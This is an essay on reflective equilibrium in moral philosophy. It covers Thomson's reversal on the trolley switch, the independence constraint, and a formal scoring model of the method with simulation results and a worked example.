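A principle that has matched people's judgements for centuries can stop matching them when people learn something new. Manuel Cordes gives the rule against double jeopardy as an example. A court acquitted William Dunlop in 1991 of murdering Julie Hogg, and he later admitted the killing several times, once to a prison nurse. Advances in DNA testing meant there could be more cases like this. Blood from a murder scene might have proved little in the early 1980s, but a laboratory could now use it to show almost for certain who had been there.

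The rule still implied that the acquitted person was safe from prosecution, which many people now judged unjust. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 therefore allows a second trial for serious offences if there is "new and compelling evidence". The strict rule had probably seemed right partly because evidence against an acquitted person seldom improved much, which nobody needed to mention while it was true.

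New facts don't always lead to this outcome. German legislators passed a similar reform in 2021, after DNA testing incriminated a man who had been acquitted of murdering Frederike von Möhlmann. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the reform down in 2023 and kept the old protection.

A discovery can also change what a principle implies while the judgement stays the same. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen holds that people can't have free will if determinism is true, that is, if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. He also thinks that moral responsibility requires free will, so a proof of determinism would commit him to saying that nobody is ever responsible for anything. He wrote that he would then probably give up a premise of his argument about free will, because he is surer that people are responsible than he is of that premise.

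Moral beliefs have much less influence on factual ones. A person can't work out how old the earth is by asking which answer suits her morality. Cordes allows one exception: when the evidence on a question such as determinism is evenly balanced, a person has some reason to prefer the answer that is consistent with her moral convictions, though any good empirical argument would override that reason. Even this seems risky. The woman in the transfusion case would be relieved to hear of another treatment, so she has reason to check the evidence for it twice.

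### What decides which belief gives way

Richard Foley complained that reflective equilibrium leaves people "to muck about", because its instruction is to resolve conflicts in whatever way they judge best. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, tries to answer such complaints with a more exact version of the method, which she takes mainly from Georg Brun and Christoph Baumberger. A person alternates between two steps. She adjusts her principles, holding her judgements fixed, so that the principles fit the judgements better and form a better theory. Then she holds the principles fixed and adjusts her judgements to fit them, while respecting the judgements she started with. She stops when neither step improves her position. Formal models of the method turn steps like these into an algorithm.

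When she decides what to adjust, she has to consider how many judgements are at stake and how firmly she holds them. If dropping a principle would leave six firm judgements unexplained, and keeping it would require her to give up one hesitant judgement, she should normally keep it. Counting is only a rough guide, though, because her judgements about six nearly identical cases may all contain the same mistake.

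Someone revising a principle should also consider how simple it is and how much it explains. The woman with the rule about parents could add an exception for blood transfusions alone, which would fit the case but wouldn't explain why transfusions are special. An exception for any refusal that endangers the child's life is no more complicated, and it also covers refusals of surgery or insulin.

Simplicity can't be the only aim, because a person could then adopt one very simple principle and reject every judgement that conflicts with it. Rechnitzer rules this out by requiring that she be able to look back and give a plausible argument for each change to her starting judgements, since otherwise she may no longer be addressing the question she began with.

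A background theory can also favour one side, as the view that parents decide for the child's sake favoured the exception for life-threatening refusals. But these considerations often conflict. The exception makes the principle fit better but also more complicated. Rechnitzer admits that there is often no clear rule for such trade-offs, and that a person may be able to defend her choice only afterwards, if it led to a more plausible position overall. Her criteria rule out some moves but don't select one from the rest, so they answer only part of Foley's complaint.

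### Giving up judgements that fit

Rawls makes the Socratic point that people may want to revise their judgements even when a principle fits them perfectly. This is puzzling if the aim is to make principles and judgements agree. For example, a man whose views on who deserves help all follow the rule that people like himself come first has no conflict to resolve.

However, he has never had to judge the rule itself, and when he sees it written down he may find it indefensible. That reaction is also a considered judgement, though a more general one, and it conflicts with all the judgements that the rule explains. The perfect fit makes his problem worse, because he can't blame his favouritism on one or two careless verdicts. Rawls pointed out that a person who dislikes the principle behind her judgements can change the judgements, whereas an astronomer who dislikes an accurate theory of the planets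 can't change how they move.

The revision may not be an improvement. Another man might read the same rule, think it describes his view well, and apply it more strictly from then on. Stating the principle gives him something new to judge, but he still has to judge it by the convictions he already has.

### Thomson's change of mind

Philosophers rarely record their adjustments clearly enough for others to follow. Judith Jarvis Thomson's article "Turning the Trolley" (2008) is useful because she gives up a judgement she had made famous. Philippa Foot had imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer away from five people and towards one. Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch and argued that the bystander may also divert it. In 2008 she decided that he may not. Rechnitzer reconstructs the article as a process of reflective equilibrium, without claiming that Thomson had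 the method in mind.

In this reconstruction, Thomson starts with two principles. According to the letting-die principle, a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. According to the killing principle, a person must not kill five people if he can kill one instead. She bases both on the view that duties not to harm people (negative duties) are much weightier than duties to help them (positive duties). She also has judgements about four cases:

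| Case | Thomson's judgement at the start | Relation to her principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge frames and executes an innocent person | The judge must not do it | Fits the letting-die principle |
| A trolley driver can carry on and hit five workmen, or steer towards one | The driver must steer towards the one | Fits the killing principle |
| A bystander can turn a driverless trolley from five workmen towards one | The bystander may turn it | Conflicts with the letting-die principle |
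| A bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge | The bystander must not push him | Fits the letting-die principle |

The driver will kill five people if he carries on, so the killing principle applies to him. The bystander at the switch would only let them die if he did nothing, so the letting-die principle implies that he must leave the switch alone. But Thomson judges that he may use it.

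Thomson could have removed the conflict by rejecting the letting-die principle, as she had in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). But then she would have needed another explanation of why the judge must not frame anyone and why the bystander must not push. By 2008 she was dissatisfied with the earlier solutions, apparently including her own.

Thomson could also have given up her judgement about the switch straight away, but Rechnitzer thinks this would have been unjustified at that point. Thomson held the judgement firmly and believed that most people shared it. It was also unclear whether the bystander at the switch was more like the driver or the bystander on the footbridge. The letting-die principle groups him with the bystander on the footbridge, but that might have been an accident. Pushing may be wrong because it violates a right that turning a switch does not.

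Thomson looked at more cases instead. In the most important one, the bystander stands on a third stretch of track and can turn the trolley towards the workman, turn it towards himself, or do nothing. Thomson judges that he must not turn it towards the workman, because someone who wants to do a good deed and can bear the loss himself must not impose it on another person. She compares this to stealing money for Oxfam when one could give one's own. She also thinks that nobody has to give up his life to save five others, so this bystander may do nothing.

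She then removed the third option and asked about two kinds of bystander. The unwilling bystander would not have sacrificed himself even if he could. Thomson argues that he can't decently think himself entitled to impose on the workman a sacrifice he would refuse to make himself. The willing bystander would have sacrificed himself. Thomson had no ready answer about him, so she considered the workman's position. The principle she had just adopted implies that the workman doesn't have to give up his life for the five. The willing bystander can't demand this sacrifice or assume that the workman would volunteer, so the bystander must leave the switch alone too.

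Every bystander is either willing or unwilling to sacrifice himself. If neither kind may turn the trolley, no bystander may, so Thomson reversed her earlier judgement. Her principles now fitted all her judgements, and she no longer had to explain why a bystander may turn the trolley but not push the man.

Rechnitzer defends the reversal by arguing that the principles had gained weight, because they now supported many other judgements, some about cases almost identical to the original one. However, she stipulates that all these judgements are about equally firm. This is doubtful for the verdict on the willing bystander, which Thomson reached by argument and didn't find among the views she already held. Thomson's verdicts on the two kinds of bystander also together amount to the conclusion that a bystander may not turn the trolley. Someone who still feels sure that a bystander may turn it has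 to reject at least one of them.

Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, rejects both. He imagines someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives. This person may have no right to feel entitled to blacken somebody else's toenail, but he still ought to do it if that is the only way to save the five. Similarly, whether a president should introduce conscription depends on the reasons for and against it, not on whether he dodged the draft when young. A bystander who would not sacrifice himself may have a poor character and still do the right thing by turning the trolley. Shaver thinks this is true even in the three-track case. A man too frightened to die for the five should do the next best thing and save them by turning the trolley onto the workman.

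Shaver has a simpler objection about the willing bystander. Most people who approve of turning the trolley already knew that the workman doesn't consent. If his lack of consent were enough to make turning it wrong, Thomson could have said so at the start, without introducing the third track.

The toenail case also raises a problem for a step that Rechnitzer added herself. To simplify Thomson's position, she reduced nine principles to three, one of which is that a negative duty outweighs a positive duty whenever they conflict. This principle is short and broad, but taken literally it implies that nobody may blacken a toenail to save five lives. Thomson had held only that negative duties are much weightier than positive ones.

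A further case counts against the killing principle. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) imagines a driver who can avoid hitting five people only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The driver will kill the five if he doesn't press the button, so the killing principle implies that he must. Kamm judges that he must not, and people who condemn the push will probably agree. If she is right, a driver may turn the trolley towards one person but may not topple one in front of it, and the puzzle Thomson hoped to remove remains for drivers.

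The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found are another reason for caution. Thomson's readers return to the switch after several cases in which turning the trolley looks selfish or presumptuous, so they may find her conclusion easier to accept at the end of the article than the next day.

Rechnitzer would not be troubled if the old intuition came back. She distinguishes an intuition from a judgement a person commits to. She thinks someone can accept that the bystander must leave the switch alone while still feeling strongly that he may turn it. By David Lewis's standard, though, that person would not yet be in equilibrium.

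Rechnitzer concludes that Thomson's position is not in reflective equilibrium, although she thinks Thomson was right to revise the judgement. Thomson's principles and judgements agree, but she did not compare her position with developed alternatives or support it with background theories. She also took for granted the distinction between killing and letting die, although nearly all of her position depends on it.

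### What background theories add

A theory of persons might supply some of the missing support. Kamm describes a view on which individual rights limit harming people for the greater good, and these rights reflect the status of persons. Someone with good reasons for this view would have a further reason to accept the letting-die principle. But if she accepted the view only because it gives the right answers about the judge and the footbridge, the view would add nothing to the support the principle already gets from those judgements.

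Norman Daniels's demand for independent support, known as the independence constraint, excludes such cases. The background theory's support for a principle must be "to some degree independent" of the principle's match with considered judgements. Otherwise, a wide equilibrium offers no more support than a narrow one. Knight, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states a stricter version, in which a judgement that supports the principle may not also support the background theory.

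Knight gives an example of the circularity that the constraint is meant to prevent. A man is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and he accepts a principle of justice that says the same. To support the principle further, he appeals to luck egalitarianism, here the view that nobody should be badly off except through a genuine choice of their own, and to hard determinism, the view that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these theories imply that nobody should be badly off, and therefore that nobody should be very badly off. The argument needs hard determinism because luck egalitarianism alone allows people to become very badly off by choice. But the man believes in hard determinism only because he is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, so he has used the same conviction twice. If he had come to hard determinism by studying causation, the two theories would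 have given his principle additional support.

D. W. Haslett objected that the constraint encourages people to hold back some of the judgements that support a principle so that they can use them for a background theory. Knight replies that they can't do this, because a judgement that supports the principle counts as support for it whether or not anyone has held it back. This is correct, but it shows a drawback of the strict version. The conviction that slavery is wrong supports both a principle of equal liberty and a theory of persons as free and equal, so a person would have to leave it out of her case for the theory. Daniels's own, more lenient wording lets a theory share some of its support with the principle as long as the theory also has some of its own, and this seems enough to exclude the circular argument.

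Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is superfluous, since anyone who made up her background beliefs to suit her moral judgements would not be following the method. Knight answers that the main worry is accidental fit rather than deliberate cheating. A principle may happen to fit all the judgements a person has considered, just as "all the coins in my pocket are copper" may be true without being a law of nature. Scientists can recognise an accidental generalisation because it has no connection with the rest of their theory, and Daniels wanted to use background theories in the same way to identify moral principles that fit only by accident.

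Other critics, including DePaul, reply that a person could find accidental generalisations by considering enough cases. This works when someone can think of a case in which the principle gives the wrong answer, as Kamm did with the button. It doesn't work for the man whose judgements all favour people like himself, because his verdicts on new cases will come from the same bias and fit the same rule. Psychological research on how people come to favour their own group might make him suspicious of those verdicts, provided he believes it because of the evidence. M. Holmgren recommended using both tests, which is better than relying on more cases alone because each test can reveal mistakes that the other misses.

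## A formal model of the process

A person who follows Rechnitzer's version of the method still has to decide how much fit to give up for a simpler theory. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) replaced that decision with a calculation. They wanted to answer critics who suspected that reflective equilibrium was a set of metaphors that nobody could spell out consistently. A computer can run their model from start to finish, and a patient reader can follow a small example with a calculator.

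Some earlier formal work measured how well a set of beliefs coheres. It didn't separate a person's judgements from her theory, so it couldn't represent how she revises each in light of the other.

### Sentences, commitments and theories

The model represents a topic by a sentence pool, which is a finite list of sentences and their negations. The pool stays the same throughout a run, as do the inferential relations, which are valid arguments whose premises and conclusions all come from the pool.

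The main example has seven sentences, s1 to s7. The first, s1, implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6. The second, s2, implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. Beisbart and colleagues give these sentences no content, because the model uses only the relations between them. The following reading fits the pattern:

| Sentence | A possible reading | If s1 is true | If s2 is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
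| s1 | A person must always keep her promises | – | False |
| s2 | If one option does more good than any other, a person must take it | False | – |
| s3 | She must keep a promise when breaking it would do exactly as much good | True | Open |
| s4 | She must keep a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good | True | False |
| s5 | She must keep a promise when keeping it would do more good | True | True |
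| s6 | She must break a promise to meet a friend if she can save a stranger's life only by breaking it | False | True |
| s7 | She must help a lost child when she has made no promises and has nothing better to do | Open | True |

A person's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts. She doesn't need a view on every sentence. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but she can contradict herself in less obvious ways. For example, she might accept s2 and s4 without noticing that s2 rules out s4.

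Her theory is also a set of sentences from the pool, called its principles. Unlike her commitments, a theory has to be fully consistent, so no theory can contain both s1 and s2. The content of a theory is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves. If her only principle is s2, the content of her theory is s2, s5, s6, s7, not-s1 and not-s4. Any sentence can be a principle, even a judgement about a single case.

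### Three scores

The model scores a person's position on three things. *Account* measures how well her theory fits her commitments. To calculate it, go through the seven sentences one by one and add up penalties:

- 1 if her theory implies the opposite of what she accepts;
- 1 if she has a commitment and her theory implies nothing either way;
- 0.3 if her theory implies something and she has no view;
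- 0 if they agree, or if she has no view and the theory implies nothing.

Call the total *D*, and call the number of sentences *N*, counting each sentence and its negation once. Then account is

A = 1 − (*D*/*N*)²

The third penalty gives her a reason to accept what her theory implies. Because the formula squares the total, small misfits lower the score only slightly, and each further misfit lowers it by more than the one before. With seven sentences, a first penalty of 1 lowers the score by 1/49 and a second lowers it by another 3/49.

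*Faithfulness* measures how well her current commitments preserve her initial ones. The formula is the same, but *D* is now the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments does not reduce faithfulness.

*Systematicity* rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles. If a theory has *p* principles and *c* sentences in its content, then

S = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)²

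and a theory with no principles scores 0. The theory consisting of s1 and s7 has seven sentences in its content and scores 0.980. The theory consisting of s3 and s7 implies nothing beyond itself and scores 0.750.

The overall score is a weighted sum, Z = αA + βS + γF, where F is faithfulness and the three weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In the main example, α is 0.35, β is 0.55 and γ is 0.10. A global optimum is a state with the highest possible Z, given the initial commitments.

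In *Virtuously Circular*, a doctoral thesis on the model, Freivogel (2023) points out a flaw in the measure of systematicity. A theory with one principle always scores 1, however little it implies, so "she must help a lost child" scores the same as "she must do the most good". He suggests scoring simplicity and scope separately.

The model also counts every commitment equally, however firmly a person holds it. Goodman and Knight both expected people to give up weakly held judgements more readily, which the model can't currently represent. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily add weights for individual commitments but left them out to limit the number of adjustable quantities.

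### The two rules

A run starts with a set of initial commitments and any theory, or none. The person then applies two rules in turn:

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose, from all consistent theories, the one that gives the highest Z.
2. Keep the theory fixed and choose, from all sets of commitments without a flat contradiction, the one that gives the highest Z.

If her current theory or set of commitments ties for the highest score, she keeps it. If only new options tie for the highest score, she picks one of them at random. She stops when both rules leave her position unchanged, and that position is a resting state.

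Faithfulness doesn't depend on the theory, so the first rule only weighs account against systematicity. Systematicity doesn't depend on the commitments, so the second rule weighs account against faithfulness.

The model doesn't quite match how people revise moral beliefs, because the person in it surveys every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at every step. Goodman, by contrast, described people who amend one thing at a time. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that a more realistic rule could allow the person to change at most one commitment per step.

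### A run by hand

Suppose a woman starts with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. On the reading above, she thinks that people should keep their promises even when breaking one would do slightly more good, but not when a life is at stake, and that they should help lost children. Her opinions are consistent, but none of them implies another, and neither s1 nor s2 fits them all.

Beisbart and colleagues list the revisions in this run, and the scores below follow from their formulas, assuming that she starts without a theory:

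| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Accepts s3 to s7, with no theory | 0.490 | 0 | 1 | 0.271 |
| 1 | Adopts s2 and s3 as principles | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accepts s2 and not-s1, and replaces s4 with not-s4 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops s3 as a principle | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drops s3 as a commitment | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
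| 5 and 6 | None | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In step 1, the theory consisting of s2 and s3 agrees with four of her commitments. It contradicts s4, which adds a penalty of 1. It also implies s2 and not-s1, on which she has no view, and each of these adds a penalty of 0.3. The total penalty is 1.6, so account is 1 − (1.6/7)², or 0.948.

She could instead make each of her five commitments a principle, which would raise account to 0.993 but lower systematicity to 0.673, for a Z of 0.818. If she adopted s2 alone, Z would be 0.952. The theory of s1 and s7 scores the same as the one she adopts, so she chooses between them at random.

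In step 2, she brings her commitments into line with the theory. Replacing s4 lowers weighted faithfulness by 0.002, but keeping it would have lowered weighted account by 0.007, so she gives it up.

Her theory and commitments now match perfectly, but in step 3 she finds that s3 isn't worth keeping as a principle. Dropping it leaves one commitment uncovered, a loss of 0.007, but gains 0.011 in systematicity. In step 1, the loss from leaving s3 out would have been 0.030, because the theory already fitted her commitments less well and the squared penalty made each further misfit count for more.

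At step 4, she narrowly decides to drop s3 as a commitment, because dropping it loses 0.0061 in faithfulness, while keeping it would continue to lose 0.0071 in account. After that, neither rule changes anything.

She ends up thinking that when one option does the most good, people must choose it. She has kept three of her five opinions, reversed the one about breaking a promise for a slight gain, and no longer has a view about promises when the outcomes are equally good. No state has a higher Z, though one other has the same Z.

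Choosing s1 and s7 in step 1 leads to that other state. The woman would then conclude that people must always keep their promises, deny that anyone must break a promise to save a stranger, and have no view about the lost child. A random choice between two equally good theories can thus lead her to opposite moralities.

Most starting points are less evenly balanced. In another of the paper's examples, the person starts with not-s6 instead of s6. Her commitments now count against s2, and she ends up with s1. In a third example, she starts with s2, s3, s4 and s5, which are inconsistent because s2 implies not-s4. She gives up s2, since s1 implies the other three. Both critics and defenders of the method would probably expect this result, which is some evidence that the formulas capture the informal idea.

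### Why every run stops

Beisbart and colleagues prove that Z never falls during a run. At each step, the person chooses the option with the highest Z, and her current theory or set of commitments is always one of the options. She keeps her current option if it ties for the best, so she changes something only if doing so raises Z.

Every run must stop. Each step raises Z, so she can never return to a state she has left. The number of states is finite, so she must eventually run out of improvements. In the seven-sentence example, Freivogel counts 1,163 possible theories and 2,186 possible sets of commitments, which combine into about 2.5 million states. In practice, runs usually end after a few steps.

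The proof shows that the person's position improves by the standard of Z, but it doesn't answer Brandt's objection that the person's initial judgements lack credibility.

### Resting states that fall short

A resting state is not always a global optimum. A person following the two rules changes one side at a time, so she can miss an improvement that requires changing both together. Freivogel compares the states to the squares of a chessboard. Someone looking for the best state overall can see the entire board, but someone following the rules can see only one row or column at each step.

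A small example, which isn't from the paper, shows how this happens. Suppose a man starts with only two commitments. He thinks that promises matter when the outcomes are equally good (s3), and he denies that people must always do the most good (not-s2). The principle s1 implies both. If he adopted s1 and accepted everything that follows from it, his Z would be 1, the maximum.

He never gets there. In his first step, adopting s1 would incur a total penalty of 1.2, because it implies four things on which he has no view. Adopting s3 as his whole theory incurs a penalty of 1, because it leaves only one commitment uncovered. He therefore adopts s3, with a Z of 0.993 instead of 0.990. (He could equally well adopt not-s2, with a similar result.) He then gives up not-s2 because his theory doesn't imply it, even though it conflicted with nothing else he accepted. This raises Z to 0.998, and the process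 stops. His theory and commitments now match perfectly, but they consist of a single opinion about promises in cases where the outcomes are equal.

This example depends partly on the flaw Freivogel found, since s3 gets the maximum score for systematicity even though it implies only itself. But the difficulty is more general. Someone who has adjusted their theory and commitments to fit each other may be unable to improve their position by changing either one alone, even though a better position exists.

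How often the resting state is a global optimum depends on the setting. Beisbart and colleagues ran the model on their seven-sentence example from 500 random starting points, with the same weights as above, and it reached a global optimum in 95 per cent of cases. When they used their four worked examples and varied the weights at random, the figure was 88 per cent.

Of these optimal resting states, 75 per cent in the first test and 65 per cent in the second were what they call full equilibria, in which the commitments match the content of the theory exactly. The rest had the highest possible Z but still contained some misfit, because removing it would have reduced simplicity or faithfulness too much.

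Freivogel's thesis shows how strongly the second figure depends on the weights. He generated ten random sets of inferential relations, each with seven sentences, and ran the model on each from 100 starting points, using 276 combinations of weights. When account had more weight than faithfulness, an average of 74 per cent of the optimal resting states were full equilibria. When it had equal or less weight, 13 per cent were. When account had more than three times the weight of faithfulness, as it does in the main example, the share was 93 per cent.

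Because ties were broken at random, these runs could end in 674,297 resting states in total. Only 11.5 per cent of these were both optimal and full. This figure covers many combinations of weights that nobody would recommend, but it shows how much the high success rates in the paper depend on choosing good weights.

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), Freivogel and Cacean compared the original model with three variants over a much wider range of settings. They found that whether the models reached global optima and full equilibria depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, so they drew no general conclusion about how well any variant performs. In Freivogel's own tests, success rates fell slightly as the pool grew from six sentences to nine. Any real moral question involves far more than nine, so the figure of 95 per cent is weak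 evidence of how often actual people would find the best position.

The process can come to rest in a state that isn't optimal, which also raises the question of whether a person is justified by following the right rules or by the state she reaches. On the first view, the man with a single opinion about promises is justified, although he has missed a better position. On the second, the rules are only a means of reaching a justified state, and a person should swap them for better ones if she can. Beisbart and colleagues mostly take the second view. They also prove that for every global optimum, some run leads to it, but the proof has the person start with the optimum's own commitments, which is little help to someone still looking for them.

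### What has to stay fixed

The proof that every run stops assumes that several things stay fixed, though people often change them when they reflect. The first is the sentence pool. Schmidt's definition lets a person add any theory she thinks worth considering, but in the model she can choose only from principles that were in the pool at the start. If she could keep adding sentences, the number of possible states would keep growing, and the proof would no longer guarantee that the run stops.

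A late addition can also change where the woman in the worked example ends up. She had to choose between always keeping promises and always doing the most good because the pool contained nothing more moderate. The pool could include an eighth sentence, s8: a person must keep a promise unless breaking it would do much more good, in which case they must break it. This implies s3, s4, s5 and s6. If s8 is available from the start, it ends up as her only principle, and Z is 0.998. She gives up only s7, about the lost child, which s8 doesn't imply.

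Now suppose that she thinks of s8 only after she has settled on s2. She rejects s8 and keeps her current position, which has a Z of 0.994, because the first rule compares theories by how well they fit her current commitments, and she has already revised those to fit s2. She could reach the better position only by changing her theory and commitments together.

The inferential relations also have to stay fixed. Beisbart and colleagues call their model one of narrow reflective equilibrium because it has no separate place for background theories. They suggest including these indirectly, by counting an argument as valid if it is valid given the relevant background theories. But changing a background theory changes what the principles imply, which would alter the scores of many states at once. A state that the person had rightly abandoned might then become the best one again.

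This restriction makes the model an awkward account of Goodman's method, because Goodman was writing about which inferences to accept. A philosopher could add claims about inference to the pool of sentences, but she would still need a fixed set of inferential relations to work out what follows from them.

The weights must also stay the same from one round to the next. Suppose that the woman in the worked example always gives faithfulness a weight of 0.20. She starts with 0.45 for account and 0.35 for systematicity, then swaps these two weights after each round. At the end of the first round, her theory consists of s2 and s3. In the second, systematicity has more weight than account, so she drops s3 from her theory, although she still accepts it as a commitment. In the third, account has more weight again, so she puts s3 back, and the cycle repeats forever.

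Real people don't usually change their standards on such a regular schedule, but they do sometimes decide halfway through that they have cared too much about having a simple theory. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether one set of weights is characteristic of reflective equilibrium, whether the right weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. In the last case, the model can describe many ways of changing one's mind but offers little guidance about which to follow.

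Finally, the model always measures faithfulness against the initial commitments. If the woman reset this baseline to her latest commitments after each round, the run would still stop, because resetting it could only raise her faithfulness score. But she could then move a long way from her starting point in small steps.

She might also add new judgements to the record after an experience such as seeing the film in Knight's example. The model doesn't allow this. Adding them would change the scores of all the states, so she would in effect have to start a new run.

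The proof shows that a person will finish if she first settles which sentences to consider, what follows from what, how to weigh the three scores, and which judgements count as her starting point. People who use the informal method can change any of these along the way if they have a reason to, so the proof doesn't show that they will finish.

### Is the method too conservative?

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium only organises what people already believe, so those who start with prejudices will keep them in a more organised form. The model makes part of this complaint testable. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared the model with two deliberately unambitious procedures.

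In the first, which he calls streamlining, a person finds a minimal set of sentences that implies her initial commitments, and then accepts exactly what those sentences imply. In the second, simplistic adaptation, she keeps her initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. If the model did no better than these two, the critics would have a strong case.

Freivogel ran 11,250 set-ups, combining 225 sets of inferential relations with 25 sets of initial commitments and two combinations of weights. He looked at how far the final commitments were from the initial ones, whether inconsistencies survived, and how simple the final position was. The results for the two combinations of weights were very different:

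| Feature | Compared with | First combination of weights | Second combination of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the initial commitments | Streamlining | Worse | Better |
| Surviving inconsistencies | Simplistic adaptation | Worse | Better |
| Simplicity of the final position | Streamlining | Similar | Better |

He concludes that the model is not too conservative if account and systematicity have a lot of weight. For the further simulations in his thesis, he selected five combinations of weights that tended to produce full equilibria. One is the original 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Another swaps the weights for account and systematicity, and a third gives account 0.70. In all five, account has more weight than faithfulness. For contrast, he added two combinations in which account has only 0.10 and faithfulness has 0.35 or 0.55.

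As expected, the model moves further from the starting point when faithfulness counts for less. The result about inconsistencies is more informative, because the model has no separate instruction to remove them. A person in the model removes them because theories have to be consistent, so inconsistent commitments can never fit a theory perfectly. She may still keep them if faithfulness matters enough to her.

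Faithfulness needs some weight, even for someone worried about conservatism. Freivogel proves that if its weight were zero, any single principle, combined with everything it implies, would get a perfect score. In the seven-sentence example there would be fourteen equally good positions, one for each sentence and each negation, including one whose only principle is that a person need not help the lost child. The first theory someone adopts would still have to fit her initial commitments, so she wouldn't choose among the fourteen entirely at random, but the scores would give her no reason to prefer the one she reached.

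These tests answer only part of the critics' complaint. Moving a long way from one's starting point may not be an improvement, and the simulations can detect only faults of consistency, fit and simplicity. Kelly and McGrath's imagined random killer could have a Z of 1 if his initial commitments exactly matched a theory with one principle.

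## Revisable until the end, or validated stage by stage

The formal model is certain to stop only because the person settles some things before she starts, such as which sentences to consider. Other procedures also settle results along the way. They divide a task into stages, test the result of each stage, and treat whatever passes as settled input for the next. This can be called stage-wise validation, though the term isn't established in ethics.

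Mathematicians work this way when they build a proof from lemmas, smaller results that they prove first. To show that there are infinitely many prime numbers, one can start with the lemma that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. The main proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. By the lemma, the new number has a prime divisor. That divisor can't be on the list, because dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So no finite list contains all the primes. Someone reading the main proof doesn't have to think again about why the lemma is true.

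Building inspections follow the same pattern. An inspector checks the foundation trenches before the builders pour the concrete, and the wiring before they close the walls, because later work hides earlier work. Once the inspector has signed off a phase, the next crew relies on it.

Rawls's 1951 procedure was partly validated stage by stage, since nothing later could reopen the question of who counted as a competent judge. The filter for considered judgements can work in the same way. The handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* points out that someone who throws out certain judgements at the start seems to treat the rules behind the filter as immune to revision. One of those rules excludes judgements made by people who stand to gain, which looks unfair to ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interests. The handout recommends treating such rules as background theories,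 which a person can give up if they turn out to be wrong, but then no stage is settled before the next one begins.

### An argument against leaving everything open

It may seem odd to call such a process a way of validating anything. One can put the worry as an argument:

1. A judgement can support other claims only once it is settled.
2. In reflective equilibrium, no judgement is settled before the end of the process.
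3. People may never reach the end.
4. So it may be that no judgement ever supports anything.

No philosopher seems to have published the argument in this form, but several have made claims that resemble parts of it. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the process of wide reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, defend the method, but their claim that a commitment can be justified only if it belongs to a state of reflective equilibrium is close to the second premise. Joseph Raz, Peter Singer and Tristram McPherson object that the method is empty. That is a different objection, but it would also explain why the method validates nothing. Ben Martin, in *The Epistemology of Logic*, favours an account of logic that exempts some judgements from revision.

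According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Copp also raised a related objection in 1985, arguing that the method offers a drifting standard of justification because a person can change her mind while the relevant facts stay the same. She might be in equilibrium in May believing that doctors may help dying patients end their lives, and in a different equilibrium in November believing that they may not.

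If Copp is right, reaching equilibrium doesn't settle any judgements either. Rawls never said that judgements in equilibrium are immune to revision, so anyone who thinks a judgement is unsettled while it is open to revision should say the same about these. The argument would then work without its third premise. It would also apply to physics, where no result is beyond revision. But physicists routinely use the measured charge of the electron to support other claims, so the argument must contain a mistake.

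### Open to revision and doubtful

The word "settled" causes trouble because it could mean that a judgement is immune to revision, or only that a person accepts it for now and has no particular reason to doubt it.

If it means immune to revision, the first premise is false. A woman who is sure of her date of birth would still change her mind if the hospital's records and both her parents showed that she was born a day earlier. Her belief is open to revision without being doubtful, and she can use it to work out when she can draw a pension. Mathematicians also use published lemmas without first ruling out every possible mistake. They sometimes find one later, and then have to repair or withdraw whatever they had built on the lemma.

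If "settled" only means accepted for now, the first premise is more plausible. But the second is then false, because people who use reflective equilibrium accept many judgements at every point in the process.

Dellsén (2024), in *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium*, distinguishes credence, a person's degree of confidence in a claim, from acceptance. As Brun and colleagues summarise his account, a person in reflective equilibrium has credences that obey the laws of probability, and she accepts only claims that follow from the theory those credences support best among the theories that answer every question that matters in the context. She can therefore accept a claim, and reason from it, without being certain of it.

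The first premise is partly true. A judgement can't give a principle more support than it has itself, so a principle that rests on one hesitant judgement is only weakly supported. If the person later drops the judgement, she should become less confident of the principle too. But the judgement still supports the principle while she holds it, even though she may later drop it.

A more serious worry is that in reflective equilibrium, principles and judgements support each other. As Brandt objected, this mutual support can't justify them unless some judgements are credible in their own right. Beisbart and Brun accept that some must be. They add that this independent credibility is never enough by itself to justify a judgement, but that fit can increase it. They assume that fit can increase it enough to justify the judgement, and leave the proof to future formal work.

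On their view, a judgement is justified only in a state of reflective equilibrium or a close approximation to one. Someone halfway through the process may therefore have judgements with some credibility, which is more than the argument allows, but not enough for justification.

Beisbart and Brun also hold that a belief can be justified now without being final. A person can be justified in believing something at one time and not at an earlier or later time, because new information can always defeat a justification. For example, lawmakers who gave up the strict rule against double jeopardy after DNA testing arrived may still have been justified in accepting it before.

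### What provisional fixed points do

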